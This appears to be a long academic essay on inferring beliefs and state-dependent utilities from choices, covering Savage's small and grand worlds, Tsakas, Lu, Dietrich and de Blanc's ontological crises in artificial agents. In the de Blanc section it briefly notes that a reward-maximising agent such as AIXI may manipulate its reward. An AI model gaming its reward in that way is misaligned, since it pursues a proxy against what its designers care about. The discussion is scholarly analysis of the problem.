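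Errors in the other assumptions matter too. If the wife suspects that the doctors have favoured her husband, and puts his chance of getting the drug at 55 per cent, answers of 0.80 and 0.40 imply that her original probability of recovery was about 17 per cent. If she thinks that patients on the placebo benefit from extra nursing, the method reveals her belief about a patient who gets that nursing, which is not the belief the observer wanted to measure.

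If a proxy is only weakly connected with the states, small errors in the answers greatly change the result. With answers of 0.52 and 0.49, her original probability of recovery is 32 per cent. Changing the second answer to 0.48 raises that probability to 48 per cent, and few people could report their beliefs that precisely.

Tsakas compares the proxy to an *instrumental variable*, which econometricians use when they cannot defend an assumption about the variable they are interested in. They instead make a similar assumption about another variable, chosen so that the assumption is plausible. Here, the observer no longer has to assume that money is worth the same to the wife whether or not her husband recovers. The observer only has to assume that, once she knows whether he has recovered, she does not care which pill he took. This is a much better assumption, but the observer still has to supply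 it, so it does not refute Baccelli's argument that choices alone cannot identify the beliefs of such agents.

### Finding a proxy

If there is no trial, the observer may be able to use a gene that half of all men carry and that affects only recovery. The wife does not know whether her husband has it. Her original belief is the one she holds before learning whether he does, so the observer needs only r.

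Tsakas also suggests using evidence from a source that may be unreliable. The wife hears that a doctor has predicted her husband's recovery, but that there is a 50 per cent chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are random. The uninformative event is that the doctor is a charlatan, since the prediction would then give her no reason to change her mind. An observer could use the same method to find out what a financial analyst with a secret shareholding really thinks of a stock.

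However, the 50 per cent has to be her probability after she hears the prediction, which is hard to arrange. Suppose a coin toss decides whether she hears from an expert, who is right nine times out of ten, or from a charlatan. She thinks recovery unlikely, so she expects an expert to predict paralysis. If she hears a prediction of recovery, her probability that it came from an expert should fall to about 26 per cent. The exact figure depends on how likely she originally thought recovery was, which is what the observer is trying to discover.

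Tsakas's more elaborate design addresses this. The observer asks a group of experts for predictions and puts a green ball in an urn for each one who predicts recovery and a red ball for each one who predicts paralysis. The observer then adds meaningless balls, half green and half red, and draws one ball from the urn. If it is green, the observer tells the wife what share of the green balls came from experts. But if she also knows how many experts there were and how many balls the observer added, she can work out how many experts predicted recovery. That number is evidence about whether her husband will recover, so learning that the ball was meaningless would no longer return her to her original belief. A trial or a gene avoids this problem because its probability does not depend on anyone's predictions about the patient.

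### Learning from choices that vary

In *Bayesian Identification*, Lu (2019) infers the probability of a signal from how often the agent acts on it. The data, called *random choices*, record how often an agent picks each option when facing the same decision many times. Choices can look random to an observer because the agent has information the observer lacks, as Lu's earlier paper *Random Choice and Private Information* explains.

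Lu proves that random choices identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities if the observer can compare two situations, one of which gives the agent strictly more information. If the observer already knows how reliable the information is, one situation is enough.

Suppose the observer cannot see the barometer but knows that it falls on 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones. Ben bets on rain when the barometer falls and on dry weather otherwise. If he bets on rain on 40 per cent of mornings, the observer can solve the same equation as before to find that Ben's probability for rain is 1/3.

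If the observer doesn't know how reliable the barometer is, he can use Ben's bets before Ben reads it as the second situation. The observer offers Ben bets on rain at various odds and works out the probability of rain that would explain his choices if prizes mattered equally in both states. That probability is 1/2 before Ben reads the barometer. Afterwards, it is 0.8 on 40 per cent of mornings and 0.2 on the rest.

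Bayes' rule implies that the average of the probabilities an agent expects to hold after a signal must equal the probability it holds before. Here the average is (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.44, not 0.5, so the assumption that prizes matter equally in both states must be wrong. If prizes matter k times as much in rain, the observer has to divide the odds on rain by k, both before and after the signal. Only k = 2 then makes the average after the signal equal the probability before it.

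| | Share of mornings | Probability of rain if prizes matter equally | Probability of rain if they matter twice as much in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | all | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| After a fall | 40% | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| After no fall | 60% | 1/5 | 1/9 |
| Average after reading | | 0.44 | 1/3 |

The observer has now recovered Ben's probability and his relative value scales, and can also work out that the barometer falls on 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones.

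This reasoning assumes that the barometer falls as often as Ben expects it to. If it rains on half of all days, the barometer will fall on half of all mornings, whatever Ben believes. The average in the third column will then be 0.5, and the observer will wrongly conclude that Ben, like Ana, thinks rain has a probability of one half and values prizes equally in both states. The method therefore reliably reveals an agent's beliefs only when the agent's expectations are accurate.

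This matters for one of Lu's main applications. UCLA's *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* describes a manager considering candidates from a minority group. The manager may dislike hiring them (taste-based discrimination) or may use their group membership as evidence about their ability (statistical discrimination). Lu's method can distinguish the two if the manager's beliefs about the group are accurate. A manager who wrongly thinks few of the candidates are suitable would appear to gain less from hiring a suitable one, so the false belief would look like dislike.

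Tsakas also points out that Lu's method needs many independent observations. These may exist for hiring, loan approvals and medical advice, but not for one husband's illness or one presidential election. The proxy method needs only two answers from the wife, although the observer has to know the probability of the drug.

Both methods also assume that information changes an agent's beliefs but not its tastes. UC Irvine's 2016 announcement of Lu's talk, *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities*, states this assumption. *Information-dependent Utilities and Beliefs* (Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski, 2020) models people for whom it fails, because their choice of information also affects how much they value things in each state. If Ben's value scales could change with each barometer reading, the observer could rescale his utility separately after each one, and the average would no longer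 reveal anything. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) allows tastes to vary randomly along with beliefs, but assumes that utility does not depend on the state.

### Why value levels remain unknown

Suppose one of these methods has succeeded and the observer knows the agent's probability. Tsakas's second theorem describes every utility that still fits the agent's choices. For the wife, if q is a sum of money, they are

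u(q, recovers) = α₁ + 81βq,
u(q, paralysed) = α₂ + βq,

where β is positive and the same in both cases, while α₁ and α₂ can be any numbers. The observer knows that an extra dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if her husband recovers. But because α₁ and α₂ are unrelated, the observer does not know whether she wants him to recover.

She may love her husband and look forward to spending the money with him. Or she may expect him to leave her as soon as he can walk, in which case she would need the money much more. She could buy the same insurance and give the same answers about the drug in either case.

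The 2022 draft nevertheless says that the wife prefers her husband's recovery because a dollar is worth more to her if he recovers. The published paper calls the corresponding number the utility of the state. This confuses the value scale of a state with its value level. A wife who would need money for nursing if her husband stayed paralysed might value an extra dollar more in that case, and by this measure she would prefer him to stay paralysed.

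The same gap appears in recent work on medical and other treatment decisions. In one set-up from *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), a decision-maker is uncertain which type of person they are dealing with. Even an observer who knew all the decision-maker's preferences could add a different constant to the utility for each type without contradicting those preferences.

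Evidence about the weather can therefore distinguish Ana from Ben, but not Ben from Carla. To distinguish Ben from Carla, the observer would need to give Carla some influence over the weather, just as an observer would need to let the wife decide whether her husband gets the drug.

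## Does a change of ontology make values depend on the state?

Every method so far holds the agent's states and outcomes fixed and looks for the probabilities and utilities that go with them. But agents also revise their states and outcomes. Someone who has thought only about "fruit" may start to distinguish ripe fruit from unripe, and chemists stopped describing fires in terms of phlogiston. An agent's *ontology* is the set of states and outcomes it uses to represent the world. When the ontology changes, an outcome that seemed equally good in every state may turn out to be better in some states than in others, even if the agent's tastes haven't changed.

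### Four kinds of change

In *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, Dietrich (2018) describes two ways an ontology can be limited. It is coarse if it lumps different possibilities together, and non-exhaustive if it leaves some out. Dietrich imagines a planner deciding where on an island to build a nuclear power plant. If the planner never thinks of a tsunami, the set of states is non-exhaustive. If the planner thinks of a tsunami but not of the direction it might come from, the set is coarse. Outcomes can be coarse or non-exhaustive in the same ways. There are therefore four kinds of change, because a change can affect the coarseness or the exhaustiveness of either the states or the outcomes.

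| Change | Example with outcomes | Example with states | Possible effect on the old values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | "Fruit" becomes "ripe fruit" and "unripe fruit" | "Tsunami" becomes four states, one for each direction | The value of an old outcome may vary with the state |
| Merging | "Ripe fruit" and "unripe fruit" become "fruit" | The four directions become "tsunami" | Several values become one average |
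| Adding | The planner realises that the plant could also heat homes | The planner realises that a tsunami is possible | An old outcome may have a different value in the new state |
| Abandoning | A chemist stops believing in phlogiston | The planner learns that no tsunami can reach the island | The old value may have nothing left to apply to |

*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) formally distinguishes splitting, which divides the existing possibilities more finely, from adding, which introduces new ones. Bradley models growing awareness with the same two operations, which *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) calls refinement and expansion.

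Dietrich points out that most research on such changes has dealt with states, where only the probabilities need revising. If outcomes can change too, so must utilities. In Dietrich's theory, the agent may have to multiply the utilities of the surviving outcomes by a positive number and add a constant, and in general no choice of scale avoids this. But the adjustment is the same in every state. It applies only to outcomes that survive intact, so it does not determine the utility of an outcome that the agent has split.

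### The value of a split outcome

Suppose an agent has been choosing in terms of a coarse outcome x and now sees that x covers several finer outcomes y. Each finer outcome has a utility u(y), which is the same in every state. Let P(y|x, s) be the probability that the agent will end up with y if it receives x in state s. Receiving x in state s is then a lottery over the finer outcomes, and its value is

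U(x, s) = Σ P(y|x, s)·u(y),

where the sum runs over the finer outcomes that x covers. An act f that yields coarse outcomes has an expected utility of

Σ p(s)·U(f(s), s), summed over states.

This is the formula for state-dependent utility, although nothing in the finer ontology has a value that depends on the state. The value of x varies with the state whenever the mix of finer outcomes varies, unless the agent doesn't care which of them it gets or the differences cancel out.

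For example, a grocer bets on the summer weather, and the prizes are crates of fruit. After a warm summer 80 per cent of the fruit in a crate is ripe, and after a cool summer only 40 per cent is. Unripe fruit is worthless to the grocer, and the value of ripe fruit is proportional to the amount, with a fully ripe crate worth 1. The grocer gives a warm summer a probability of 1/3.

| | Warm summer | Cool summer |
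|---|---|---|
| Grocer's probability | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Share of the fruit that is ripe | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Value of a crate | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Expected utility of a ticket for one crate in that state | 0.267 | 0.267 |

The grocer is indifferent between the two tickets. If we assumed that a crate is equally good after either summer, we would conclude that the grocer gives each summer a probability of 1/2. This is the same rescaling that makes Ben choose like Ana, but here we can see where the different value scales come from.

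The value of a crate partly reflects a belief, because P(y|x, s) is the grocer's opinion about how much of the fruit will be ripe. If the grocer hears that only 20 per cent will be ripe after a cool summer, the value of a crate in that state falls to 0.2, though the grocer likes ripe fruit as much as ever. Evidence about what a coarse prize contains can therefore change its value, which is a problem for the methods of Lu and Tsakas because they assume that evidence does not change values.

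A change of ontology can create state dependence or only explain it, depending on how the agent valued things before. An experienced grocer may have noticed that crates are more useful after warm summers without asking why. For this grocer, the value of a crate already depended on the state, and the idea of ripeness only explains why. A newcomer who had never thought about what was in the crates may have valued them equally after any summer. For the newcomer, the value of a crate becomes state-dependent when "fruit" splits into "ripe fruit" and "unripe fruit".

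Splitting a state can have the same effect. If the grocer did not distinguish warm summers from cool ones, a crate would have a single value of (1/3 × 0.8) + (2/3 × 0.4) = 0.533. Once the grocer distinguishes them, a crate has two values, 0.8 and 0.4. Merging the two states restores the average, which depends on how likely the grocer thinks each kind of summer is.

Splitting an outcome often forces the agent to split states too. Suppose the prize is a single piece of fruit, the outcomes are "ripe" and "unripe", and the states are only "warm summer" and "cool summer". An act must assign one outcome to each state, so "take the fruit" is not an act. The agent needs either finer states, such as "warm summer, and this piece is ripe", or acts that yield lotteries. Dietrich calls an act representable in an ontology only if the states are fine enough to determine which of the ontology's outcomes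 the act yields.

### Hidden and visible dependence

The grocer's crates are an example of *hidden dependence*. Each crate is worth 0.8 after a warm summer and 0.4 after a cool one, so only the value scale differs between the states. The grocer prefers more crates to fewer after either summer and, like the downhearted Mr Smith, satisfies all of Savage's axioms. No choice among bets paid in crates can show that the value of a crate depends on the weather.

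Hidden dependence can also affect value levels. Every prize in the example, including "no crates", covers two finer outcomes, one with a warm summer and one with a cool summer. If the grocer enjoys warm summers, every prize is better by the same amount in the warm state.

In an extreme case, hidden dependence makes a state null. Suppose that no fruit ripens after a late frost. Ten crates are then worth no more than none, so the grocer doesn't care what a bet pays in that state. Savage's method would give the frost a probability of zero, however likely the grocer thinks it is. Unlike the expert who dreads an election result, the grocer has no strong feelings about the state, and a bet paid in jam would be enough to show that the grocer gives frost a probability above zero.

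Adding jam as a second prize can also produce *visible dependence*, which violates P3. Suppose a jar of jam is worth 0.6 after either summer. The grocer prefers a jar for certain to a crate for certain, since the crate's average value is only 0.533. But on learning that the summer was warm, the grocer prefers the crate, because it is now worth 0.8. The ranking of the two prizes depends on the state, and an observer can discover this by offering the same choice before and after the weather is known.

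Dependence can also lead to a violation of P4. Suppose the summer heat ruins half of a second crate before the grocer can use it, so that two crates are worth 1.2 after a warm summer and 0.8 after a cool one. When the prize is one crate, the grocer is indifferent between betting on a warm summer and betting on a cool one. When the prize is two crates, the bet on a warm summer is worth 1/3 × 1.2 = 0.4 and the bet on a cool one is worth 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.533, so the grocer prefers to bet on a cool summer. P3 still holds if crates are the only prizes, because two are better than one in both states. Baccelli gives a case of the reverse, the ascetic Mr Smith, in which P3 fails and P4 holds.

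### Small worlds and grand worlds

Savage had already analysed this mechanism in 1954. The things we call outcomes in everyday decisions are usually uncertain themselves. In one example, Jones has a thousand dollars and can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep the money. The value of each option depends on what happens later, although it is natural to treat all three as certain outcomes. The convertible's fragility will be worth accepting only if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm. Either car would be a mistake if someone in the family fell ill and the money ran out, while inflation would make almost any durable purchase look good.

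Savage calls the everyday description of a decision a *small world* and the complete one the *grand world*. A state of the small world is a set of grand-world states. An outcome in the small world is an *act* in the grand world, because what it leads to depends on details that the small world omits. In the grocer example, "a crate" is a small-world outcome, but in the grand world it yields ripe or unripe fruit depending on the weather and much else. Savage treats the two worlds as fixed, whereas Dietrich's agents can move from one coarse description to another, which is an ontology change.

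Savage asks which of his postulates a small world satisfies if the grand world satisfies them all. P1 (a consistent ranking of acts) and P2 (the sure-thing principle) always hold in the small world too. P3 and P4 may fail, as they do for the grocer, although P4 cannot fail if there are only two prizes. Savage calls a small world that satisfies all the postulates a *pseudo-microcosm*. If the probabilities and utilities inferred from it also agree with those of the grand world, it is a *microcosm*.

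The difference between the two comes down to a formula. Let g and h be two prizes, with h the better one. If P(B) is the agent's actual probability for an event B, the probability inferred from bets in the small world is

Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where E(h − g) is the average difference in value between the prizes and E(h − g | B) is the average difference if B happens. The inferred probability is therefore too high for events that make the better prize more valuable than usual. If g is no crates and h is one crate, the difference is 0.8 after a warm summer and 0.533 on average, so the inferred probability of a warm summer is 1/3 × 0.8/0.533 = 1/2.

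Savage was surprised to find that the utilities are correct even when the probabilities are not. In any pseudo-microcosm, a prize's utility in the small world is its average value in the grand world. An observer could correctly infer that the grocer values a crate for certain at 0.533, eight ninths as much as a jar of jam, but be wrong about the probabilities the grocer assigns to the weather.

Savage uses a unit square to show that a pseudo-microcosm need not be a microcosm. Each grand-world state is a point with coordinates x and y, and the probability of any region is its area. Each small-world state is a vertical line, so small-world states differ only in x. The prizes are nothing and multiples of a single prize h, whose value can differ from point to point.

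Savage does not specify h, so suppose its value at each point is x + y. Along the line at x, the average of y is 1/2, so the average value of h is x + 1/2. Over the whole square, its average value is 1. The formula then gives an inferred probability density of

q(x) = (x + 1/2)/1 = x + 1/2,

whereas the true density is 1 everywhere. The agent thinks the point is equally likely to lie in the left or right half of the square, but an observer would infer a probability of 3/8 for the left half and 5/8 for the right. The agent satisfies every postulate, because doubling the prize doubles its value on every line.

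Savage noted that the two densities will typically differ in an example like this. He still thought there was little danger in practice of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a microcosm, but admitted that his failure to find a usable test was a reason for caution. The danger seems greater than he thought, because it arises whenever a prize's quality is connected with the event the agent is betting on, as is often the case with crops, cars and even money.

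### Choosing which prizes are constant

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane trace the discrepancy to the choice of constants. In Savage's small world, h counts as the same prize on every line because it has the same name, but its value in the grand world varies, as the value of the yen does in the paper's currency example.

The grocer could choose ripe fruit as the constant prize instead. To get one full crate of ripe fruit, the grocer needs 1.25 crates after a warm summer and 2.5 after a cool one. The act "1.25 crates if warm, 2.5 if cool" is therefore constant in ripe fruit, while "one crate in either case" is constant in crates. An observer who pays bets in ripe fruit will infer probabilities of 1/3 for a warm summer and 2/3 for a cool one, while an observer who pays in crates will infer 1/2 for each.

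Changing the constants can also make visible dependence disappear. The grocer's ranking of a crate against a jar of jam depends on the weather, but the ranking of a crate's worth of ripe fruit against a jar of jam does not. So whether P3 holds depends partly on the ontology we use to describe the agent's preferences, and changing it can turn a violation into compliance or the reverse. In one of Dietrich's examples, the agent at first sees an act as yielding different outcomes in two states, but after the ontology changes, sees it as yielding the same outcome in every state.

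For some agents, no set of acts can serve as constants and give a state-independent utility. *When is there state independence?* characterises the preferences for which some set can. Where several sets can, as crates and ripe fruit both can for the grocer's bets, we can't tell from the acts and their ranking which to use. We prefer ripe fruit because we are told in the example that ripeness is what the grocer cares about.

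### Describing outcomes more fully

Savage replied that apparent failures of P3, such as the picnicker's choice between a bathing suit and a tennis racket, arise because the analyst has not described the outcomes fully enough. He classes having the bathing suit as an act, not an outcome. Having the suit (x) leads to a refreshing swim (y) with probability near 1 if the picnic is by water and 0 if it is not. His reply amounts to replacing U(x, s) with u(y), so that the state affects which outcome the person gets but not how good that outcome is.

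This works well for the grocer. Once the analyst replaces "a crate" with "a given amount of ripe fruit", the grocer's utility no longer depends on the state. The replacement works because ripe fruit can exist after either summer, so bets on the weather can offer it as a prize in both states.

A refreshing swim, by contrast, cannot happen without water. Suppose we include the location in the picnic's outcomes. The two items and two states, which gave four acts before, now give four outcomes, such as "a bathing suit by the water", and 4 × 4 = 16 functions from states to outcomes. Twelve of these assign at least one state an outcome that contradicts it, such as a bathing suit by the water when there is no water. These twelve include all four constant acts, which Savage uses to rank outcomes, so the theory would have to rank the four outcomes using only acts that nobody could perform.

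The fuller description can therefore remove state-dependence from the utility, but it makes some of the acts impossible unless each finer outcome can occur in every state. That condition fails for swims and spouses, but it may hold for fruit and money.

Ontology change adds a further difficulty, because the fuller description has to use terms that the agent understands. Before thinking about ripeness, the newcomer has preferences only about crates, so there is no preference between ripe and unripe fruit for an analyst to discover. An analyst who already knows about ripeness can predict that the newcomer's preferences will change, but predicting what a later agent will prefer does not improve the description of the present one.

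It is also unclear where the description should stop. Ripe fruit may be sweet or sour, and sweetness may depend on the weather too. Savage believed that P3 would hold if the analyst carried the description to its limit. But in the discussion of Jones's car, he wrote that an outcome is an idealisation that "can perhaps never be well approximated", and that in practice uncertain acts will have to stand in for certain outcomes. If so, real decisions always take place in small worlds, and another split is always possible. A defender of Savage could answer that the description can stop short of the limit, once the remaining variety within each outcome is unrelated to the states the agent is betting on, because further splits would then make no difference. That rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowledge of distinctions that the current ontology doesn't make.

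### When an outcome disappears

In all these cases, the old outcome still exists in the new ontology. The agent can still work out the value of a crate, for example, from what is in it. But an agent may also abandon an outcome altogether. Suppose an agent's utility is a function of how much phlogiston there is, and the agent comes to believe that phlogiston does not exist. Its utility function then assigns no value to the states of the new ontology, so the agent cannot use it to compare them, but the function has not become state-dependent.

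de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. It occurs when an agent with a utility function defined in terms of one model of the world replaces that model with another, in which the utility may not be well defined. The agent has to resolve the crisis before it can plan. De Blanc's example is an artificial agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, it may find nothing in its new model that its goal refers to.

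Giving the same default value to every state that the agent cannot evaluate does not solve the problem, because the agent would then be indifferent to everything it could bring about in those states, which makes them null. Its choices would depend only on what would happen if the old physics were true, however small a probability it still gave to that.

Another solution is to define the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, which stays the same when its model changes. De Blanc cites AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which maximises a reward it receives as an input. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designers care about the world, for which the reward is only a proxy, and the agent may find ways to manipulate the reward.

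De Blanc instead proposes translating the old utility into the new ontology. The procedure applies to *finite state models*, which have a finite set of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the model moves to a new hidden state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation with a probability that depends on the new state. De Blanc assigns utilities directly to the hidden states, so these states have the same role as outcomes in Savage's theory.

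Let O₀ be the old model and O₁ the new one, with the same possible actions and observations. In each model, a matrix Tᵃ gives the probability of moving from one state to another under action a, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The procedure looks for a map φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and a map φ⁻¹ from each old state to a distribution over new ones. Despite the notation, φ⁻¹ need not be an exact inverse of φ.

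The maps should make each model able to simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, we could use φ to translate the current state into the old model, predict the result there, and use φ⁻¹ to translate it back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction. The translated states should also yield nearly the right observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation to the other. The best pair of maps minimises

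Σ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where the sums run over actions. (De Blanc's displayed formula has an extra map in each of the two terms for observations, which makes the sizes of the matrices incompatible. The version here follows the paper's explanation in words.)

The last step is to give each new state j the average value of the old states that φ assigns to it:

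U₁(j) = Σ φ(i|j)·U₀(i), summed over old states i.

This formula looks like the one for a crate of fruit, but it works in the opposite direction. The grocer uses the known values of the new, finer outcomes to work out the value of the old one, whereas de Blanc's agent knows only the values of the old states and uses them to construct values for the new ones. The grocer's weights are also beliefs about how much fruit is ripe, while de Blanc's measure how similar the parts of two models are.

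De Blanc tests the procedure on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It wants to stand at the right end. It believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers there are five. A computer searched for the best maps by starting from random values and making small improvements. This can get stuck at solutions that are not the best overall, so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best result. The table shows the resulting φ, and its last row shows what would happen if the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell instead.

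| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight on old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight on old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight on old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New value, if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New value, if the goal was old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

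The agent with de Blanc's original goal still wants to be at the right end, which seems correct. The other goal is a harder case, because the middle cell of the new corridor corresponds to nothing in the old one. The translation gives that cell about half the value of the goal, as if there were an even chance that it was "really" the old second cell. But there is no hidden fact for the agent to be uncertain about, so the procedure is setting what the agent will value from now on.

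De Blanc observes that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This holds for the old cells, which return to themselves with probability at least 0.85, but not for the new middle cell, which returns to itself with probability 0.276 and otherwise almost always becomes one of its neighbours.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models. It also uses only the structure of the two models, not the labels on their states. It therefore has no basis for distinguishing two states that respond to actions in the same way and produce the same observations, even if the agent valued only one of them. A collector who wants an original painting and not a perfect copy might lose that preference when the method translates their utility function to the new model.

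Some concepts may not need such a guess. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that model the same environment using different internal concepts, and proves that, under certain conditions, one agent's concepts are functions of the other's. The result holds approximately if the conditions do. If the concept an agent values meets these conditions, the agent's old utility has a definite translation. Temperature might be such a concept, since quantum physics can still describe how hot a room is.

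### When a change makes no difference

Splitting an outcome introduces no state-dependence if the agent does not care about the new distinction. If the grocer learns that some crates have blue labels and some have red, a crate is worth the same as before, even if the colours vary with the weather. Splitting also introduces no state-dependence if the agent does care but the mix is the same in every state. If 60 per cent of the fruit were ripe after either summer, a crate would be worth 0.6 in both, and the grocer's bets would reveal the actual probabilities, 1/3 and 2/3. The differences could also cancel out, for example if half as much fruit were ripe after a cool summer but it was twice as good.

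Splitting a state creates no new dependence if every old outcome is worth the same in all the new states. Merging states loses no information about values if every outcome is worth the same in all the states being merged. Adding a state doesn't change values in the existing states, and creates dependence only if some old outcome has a different value in the new state. The planner's discovery that a tsunami is possible creates dependence, because a finished nuclear plant is worth much less when a wave is about to hit it.

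An observer who wants only the agent's probabilities needs a weaker condition. Savage shows that the inferred probabilities are correct if the average difference in value between any two prizes is the same whichever event happens, even if the values themselves vary from event to event. In a pseudo-microcosm, a single pair of prizes with different average values is enough to establish this, so two such outcomes that really are constant in the grand world would be sufficient.

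Savage's assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state is most plausible for a lottery in which someone draws numbered tickets from a drum. For most people the numbers affect only who wins, so a car is worth the same whichever number comes up. More precisely, the assumption holds if the draw is statistically independent of everything that affects the value of the prizes. An agent could then split "a car" into a hundred finer outcomes, and bets on the draw would still reveal the same probabilities. Such independence isn't guaranteed for bets on the weather, the economy or a patient's recovery, and an agent can't check in advance whether it holds for distinctions the agent hasn't yet made.

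## After an ontology change, can an observer tell what has changed?

Before the newcomer grocer thought about ripeness, an observer paid bets in crates and inferred that the grocer gave warm and cool summers a probability of 1/2 each. Now the grocer distinguishes ripe fruit from unripe, and the observer pays in ripe fruit and infers 1/3 for a warm summer and 2/3 for a cool one. The grocer may have changed their mind about the weather, or the probabilities may differ only because the bets are paid in something else. To tell which, the observer needs some account of what stays the same when an agent's ontology changes.

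### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich replaces Savage's single ranking of acts with a family of rankings, one for each *context*. A context might be a moment in the agent's life or a way of presenting a decision. Each context has its own states and outcomes, and the agent ranks every function from those states to those outcomes. Dietrich adapts Savage's postulates into six axioms, three of which also link different contexts.

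| Axiom | What it requires within a context | What it adds between contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent ranks acts consistently | Nothing |
| 2 | The sure-thing principle holds | Redescribing the states in which two acts agree does not change the preference between them |
| 3 | Outcomes keep their ranking given any event that is not null, as in Savage's P3 | Nothing |
| 4 | The event the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize, as in P4 | This also holds for prizes from different contexts, if the states are the same |
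| 5 | The agent cares about something | Nothing |
| 6 | The agent can divide the states finely enough to measure probabilities | To do so, the agent may think of further events, such as coin tosses, without disturbing its other preferences |

Savage's version of the sixth axiom requires the agent to have infinitely many states in mind. Dietrich's agent needs only a few, as long as it could split them further. For example, it could split each state into 216 less probable ones by thinking about three throws of a die.

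Dietrich proves that an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if it maximises expected utility in every context and follows three rules when the context changes:

- **Outcomes.** If u is the utility in one context and u′ the utility in another, then u′ = a·u + b for all outcomes that exist in both, with a positive.
- **Events.** States that exist in both contexts keep the ratios of their probabilities.
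- **Risks.** Some events have the same probability in every context, and they include events as improbable as we like. Dietrich interprets them as objective risks, such as the results of coin tosses.

Suppose Ana assigns a value of 0 to getting nothing, 4 to a meal and 12 to a concert ticket, then discovers that a boat trip is also possible. Her values for the old prizes could become 1, 3 and 7, each half its old value plus 1, but not 1, 6 and 7, which would bring the meal much closer to the ticket. If she then realises that it might snow and gives snow a probability of 1/5, her probabilities for rain and dry weather must fall from 1/2 each to 2/5 each.

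The first two rules apply only to outcomes and states that survive intact. If just two outcomes survive, the first rule requires only that they keep their order, and if just one state survives, the second requires nothing. An event does not count as surviving if the agent treats it as one state in one context and as several in another. In one of Dietrich's examples, someone thinks war between two countries is likely, then splits it into an attack by the first country and an attack by the second, and finds each unlikely. The rules allow this, and they also allow "fruit" to be worth more than both "ripe fruit" and "unripe fruit".

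A stricter agent, which Dietrich calls classical, values a coarse outcome at a weighted average of the values of the finer outcomes it covers. The weights are the same in every state, so a classical agent could not value a crate at 0.8 after a warm summer and 0.4 after a cool one.

### Reverse Bayesianism and framing

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) contains a precursor of the rule about events. In ordinary Bayesian learning, an agent rules out some states and raises the probabilities of the rest proportionally. Karni and Vierø describe the opposite process, in which an agent discovers new states and lowers the probabilities of the old ones proportionally.

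Here, a state specifies which outcome each available act would lead to. With two acts and two outcomes, there are four states. Adding a third outcome creates five more states, for a total of nine, while adding a third act splits each old state in two, for a total of eight. In both cases, the probabilities of the four old states keep the same ratios, where the probability of a split state is the sum of its two parts. The agent also ranks lotteries over the old outcomes as before, so its new utility function extends the old one.

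The theory does not determine how much probability the new states receive. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory does not determine an agent's initial probabilities either. In a later generalisation by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), discovering a new outcome can also make some old states null.

An agent may also learn that something it thought impossible can happen. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The doctors did not suspect that the water let the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever breed. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, but in their theory a null state can become non-null.

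However, Karni and Vierø treat a null state as one that the agent thinks impossible, and this can mislead an observer. The political expert discussed earlier is sure that a dreaded candidate will win and thinks money would be useless afterwards, so the state in which the candidate wins is null. If the expert realises that the money could pay for emigration, that state will stop being null. An observer who follows Karni and Vierø's interpretation would wrongly conclude that the expert has just discovered that the candidate can win.

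Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, consider an agent who reads lists of events, such as those in an insurance contract. Each listed event E has a weight ν(E), and its probability is its weight divided by the total weight of the events on the list. A patient might give "surgery" a weight of 1 and "no surgery" a weight of 4, which makes the probability of surgery 1/5. If the contract instead splits "surgery" into "laminotomy" (a back operation) and "other surgery", each with a weight of 1, the probability of surgery rises to 2/6, or 1/3, and the patient will pay more for the same cover.

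In this model the utility function never changes, so any change in betting counts as a change in belief. But reading about a laminotomy might instead make the patient realise how expensive recovering from surgery would be. If the patient still gives surgery a probability of 1/5 but now values money after surgery twice as much as before, they will pay exactly as much for the cover as in Ahn and Ergin's explanation.

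### What the rules leave to convention

In each context, all three theories represent the agent with a state-independent utility. We can therefore rescale each representation as before, and we can choose different factors in different contexts.

Ana's discovery of snow illustrates this. As before, Ben gives rain a probability of 1/3, and his values are 3/2 of Ana's in rain and 3/4 of hers in dry weather. A third person, Dan, starts with Ana's beliefs and values but ends up with Ben's.

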